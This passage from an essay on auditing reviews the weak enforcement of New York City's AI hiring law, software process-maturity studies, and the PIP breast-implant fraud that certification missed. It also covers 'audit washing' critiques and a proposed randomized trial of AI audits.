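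Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency in charge had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 per cent never reached the agency.

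The agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including one to see demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the agency asks.

Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to detect. The law failed mainly because of its coverage and incentives, so its failure is weak evidence about whether a thorough process audit would work. A process auditor could have asked an employer why it thought the law didn't apply, and checked the answer against what recruiters do. But an employer could escape a process audit too if it could still decide whether to have one and whether anyone saw the result.

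### The evidence from ordinary software

Software engineers have studied the link between process and product since the 1990s, mostly with the Capability Maturity Model. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed this model to rate organisations from level 1, where work is improvised, to level 5, where teams measure their process and keep improving it. Automotive SPICE uses a similar scale.

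In *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola* (1997), Diaz and Sligo compared 34 projects in one Motorola division. The defect counts below are per million lines of code, adjusted for differences between programming languages.

| Maturity level | Defects |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 890 |
| 3 | 411 |
| 4 | 205 |
| 5 | 126 |

With each step up in level, projects had roughly half as many defects, and those at level 5 had about a seventh as many as those at level 2. Teams found these defects during development, so a low count could partly reflect less searching, although mature teams usually search harder.

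*Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) compares 30 products from one company more carefully, accounting for differences such as size. Higher maturity was again associated with better quality. It took extra effort, but teams saved even more effort by having fewer faults to fix.

*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (2012) is perhaps the most useful study for AI. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter analysed 7,545 defects from a software company and found that severe defects were less likely where the process was more mature. The benefit was greater for large or complex systems and smaller when the requirements were ambiguous or incomplete. AI systems are usually complex and have incomplete requirements, so it's hard to guess which effect would be larger.

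None of these researchers assigned maturity levels at random, so good managers and experienced programmers might explain both why a division reached level 5 and why it wrote good code. Because a defect is a departure from what the software was supposed to do, the figures support the claim that a disciplined process produces what the team intended, but they don't measure whether what the team intended was good.

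### A certified process and a fraudulent product

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to about 300,000 women around the world. European law required an outside body to approve its quality system, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland did so. The approved design called for medical-grade silicone gel, but for years PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved industrial silicone.

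TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. They never inspected its business records or had implants tested. Employees later described hiding the industrial silicone before the visits. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. A court sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

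PIP's written process was sound, and the women would have received the approved gel if the company had followed it. The auditors' mistake was relying on what the company chose to show them on days it knew about in advance. The table compares the evidence that could have exposed PIP with the equivalent evidence for the benefits tool.

| Evidence | What it could have shown at PIP | Equivalent for the benefits tool |
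| --- | --- | --- |
| Design file and announced visits | Nothing, because both described the approved gel | The supplier's own account of how it trained the tool |
| Purchases compared with output | Too little approved gel for the number of implants sold | More computing time on the bill than in the training log |
| A test of the product on sale | The wrong silicone | A running model whose hash doesn't match the approved one |
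| A surprise visit | Containers of industrial silicone | Logs that the auditor copies without notice |
| Private interviews | Workers who knew what they had hidden | Engineers who know of an unrecorded data source |
| Complaints | Ruptures, but only after women had been harmed | Successful appeals by claimants |

Checking PIP's invoices would probably have been the cheapest way to catch the company, and a laboratory test the most certain. Private interviews with workers would have been less reliable, since they might have feared for their jobs. The Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if they saw signs that a device might not comply. The EU's medical device rules now require a surprise visit at least once every five years, together with tests of sample devices.

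The fraud shows that anyone relying on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which also covers a management system, should ask whether the certifier looked at anything the company hadn't prepared. A single case can't establish how often certification fails.

### Audit as ritual

In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, Michael Power observed that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself. An organisation can respond by creating a separate layer of paperwork for the auditors while its staff carry on as before. Since outsiders can seldom tell whether an audit worked, a scandal tends to lead to more auditing rather than to doubts about auditing.

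Much of this fits the evidence on AI. AstraZeneca's auditors examined controls and documents, and one interviewee said, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" In New York, some news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free of bias, although the law only required them to publish some ratios. Gerchick and colleagues cite concerns about "audit washing", in which an audit makes a harmful system look respectable.

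Manheim and colleagues make a similar charge of "safety-washing" against AI companies that audit themselves. They especially criticize audits that developers use for their own debugging. If an auditor finds that a model is dangerous, but the company quietly adjusts it and the final report omits the problem, the audit has helped release the model without telling anyone how it was built. They want auditors to report such failures even after the company has fixed them, as a financial auditor would report a material misstatement. They would also see it as a warning sign if a company had no record of catching its own safety failures.

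A better answer to Power is that ritual audits can be detected. The comptroller exposed New York's superficial reviews by repeating them, and the experiment in Gujarat showed that auditors report more truthfully when somebody repeats their measurements. This answer is stronger than saying that an imperfect audit is better than none, because a worthless certificate can persuade a buyer to stop asking questions, as PIP's may have done.

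However, finding problems in an audit doesn't guarantee that they will be fixed. The same comptroller also examined how New York City governs its own AI and made recommendations in 2023. A follow-up in 2026 found that the city had only partly carried them out, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that it had documented a record number of algorithmic tools that March.

Manheim and colleagues propose independent boards, with members from industry and from the groups that AI affects, to keep updating the standards for AI audits. This would address one of the worst problems, that companies can choose which standard to meet. But Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that industries have captured such bodies before, and nobody has tried one for AI yet.

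### The comparisons nobody has run

Researchers have studied how to audit AI development much more than whether it works. Nobody has yet compared:

- AI projects that received a process audit with similar projects that didn't, to see which systems treated people better
- a process audit and a product audit of the same systems, to see which finds more of the serious faults
- two independent audit teams working on the same AI project, to see whether they reach the same opinion
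- AI developers' audit results with the harm their systems caused over the following years.

Kim and colleagues' pilots don't fill any of these gaps, since they had one team of assessors and no later measurements.

A fair trial could test whether auditing leads to better AI systems. California's workplace safety agency used to choose some high-risk firms for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine, Toffel and Johnson found 9.4 per cent fewer injuries at these firms than at similar firms the agency hadn't picked. A government could likewise choose at random which of its AI projects to audit this year and which to audit later. Testers who didn't know which projects had been audited would then look for serious faults in all of them.

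If 20 per cent of unaudited systems had a serious fault and auditing halved that figure, the trial would need about 200 systems in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The 433 systems that the Netherlands Court of Audit counted in 2024 would have been just enough, if the agencies had agreed to take part and had defined a serious fault before randomly assigning systems to the groups.
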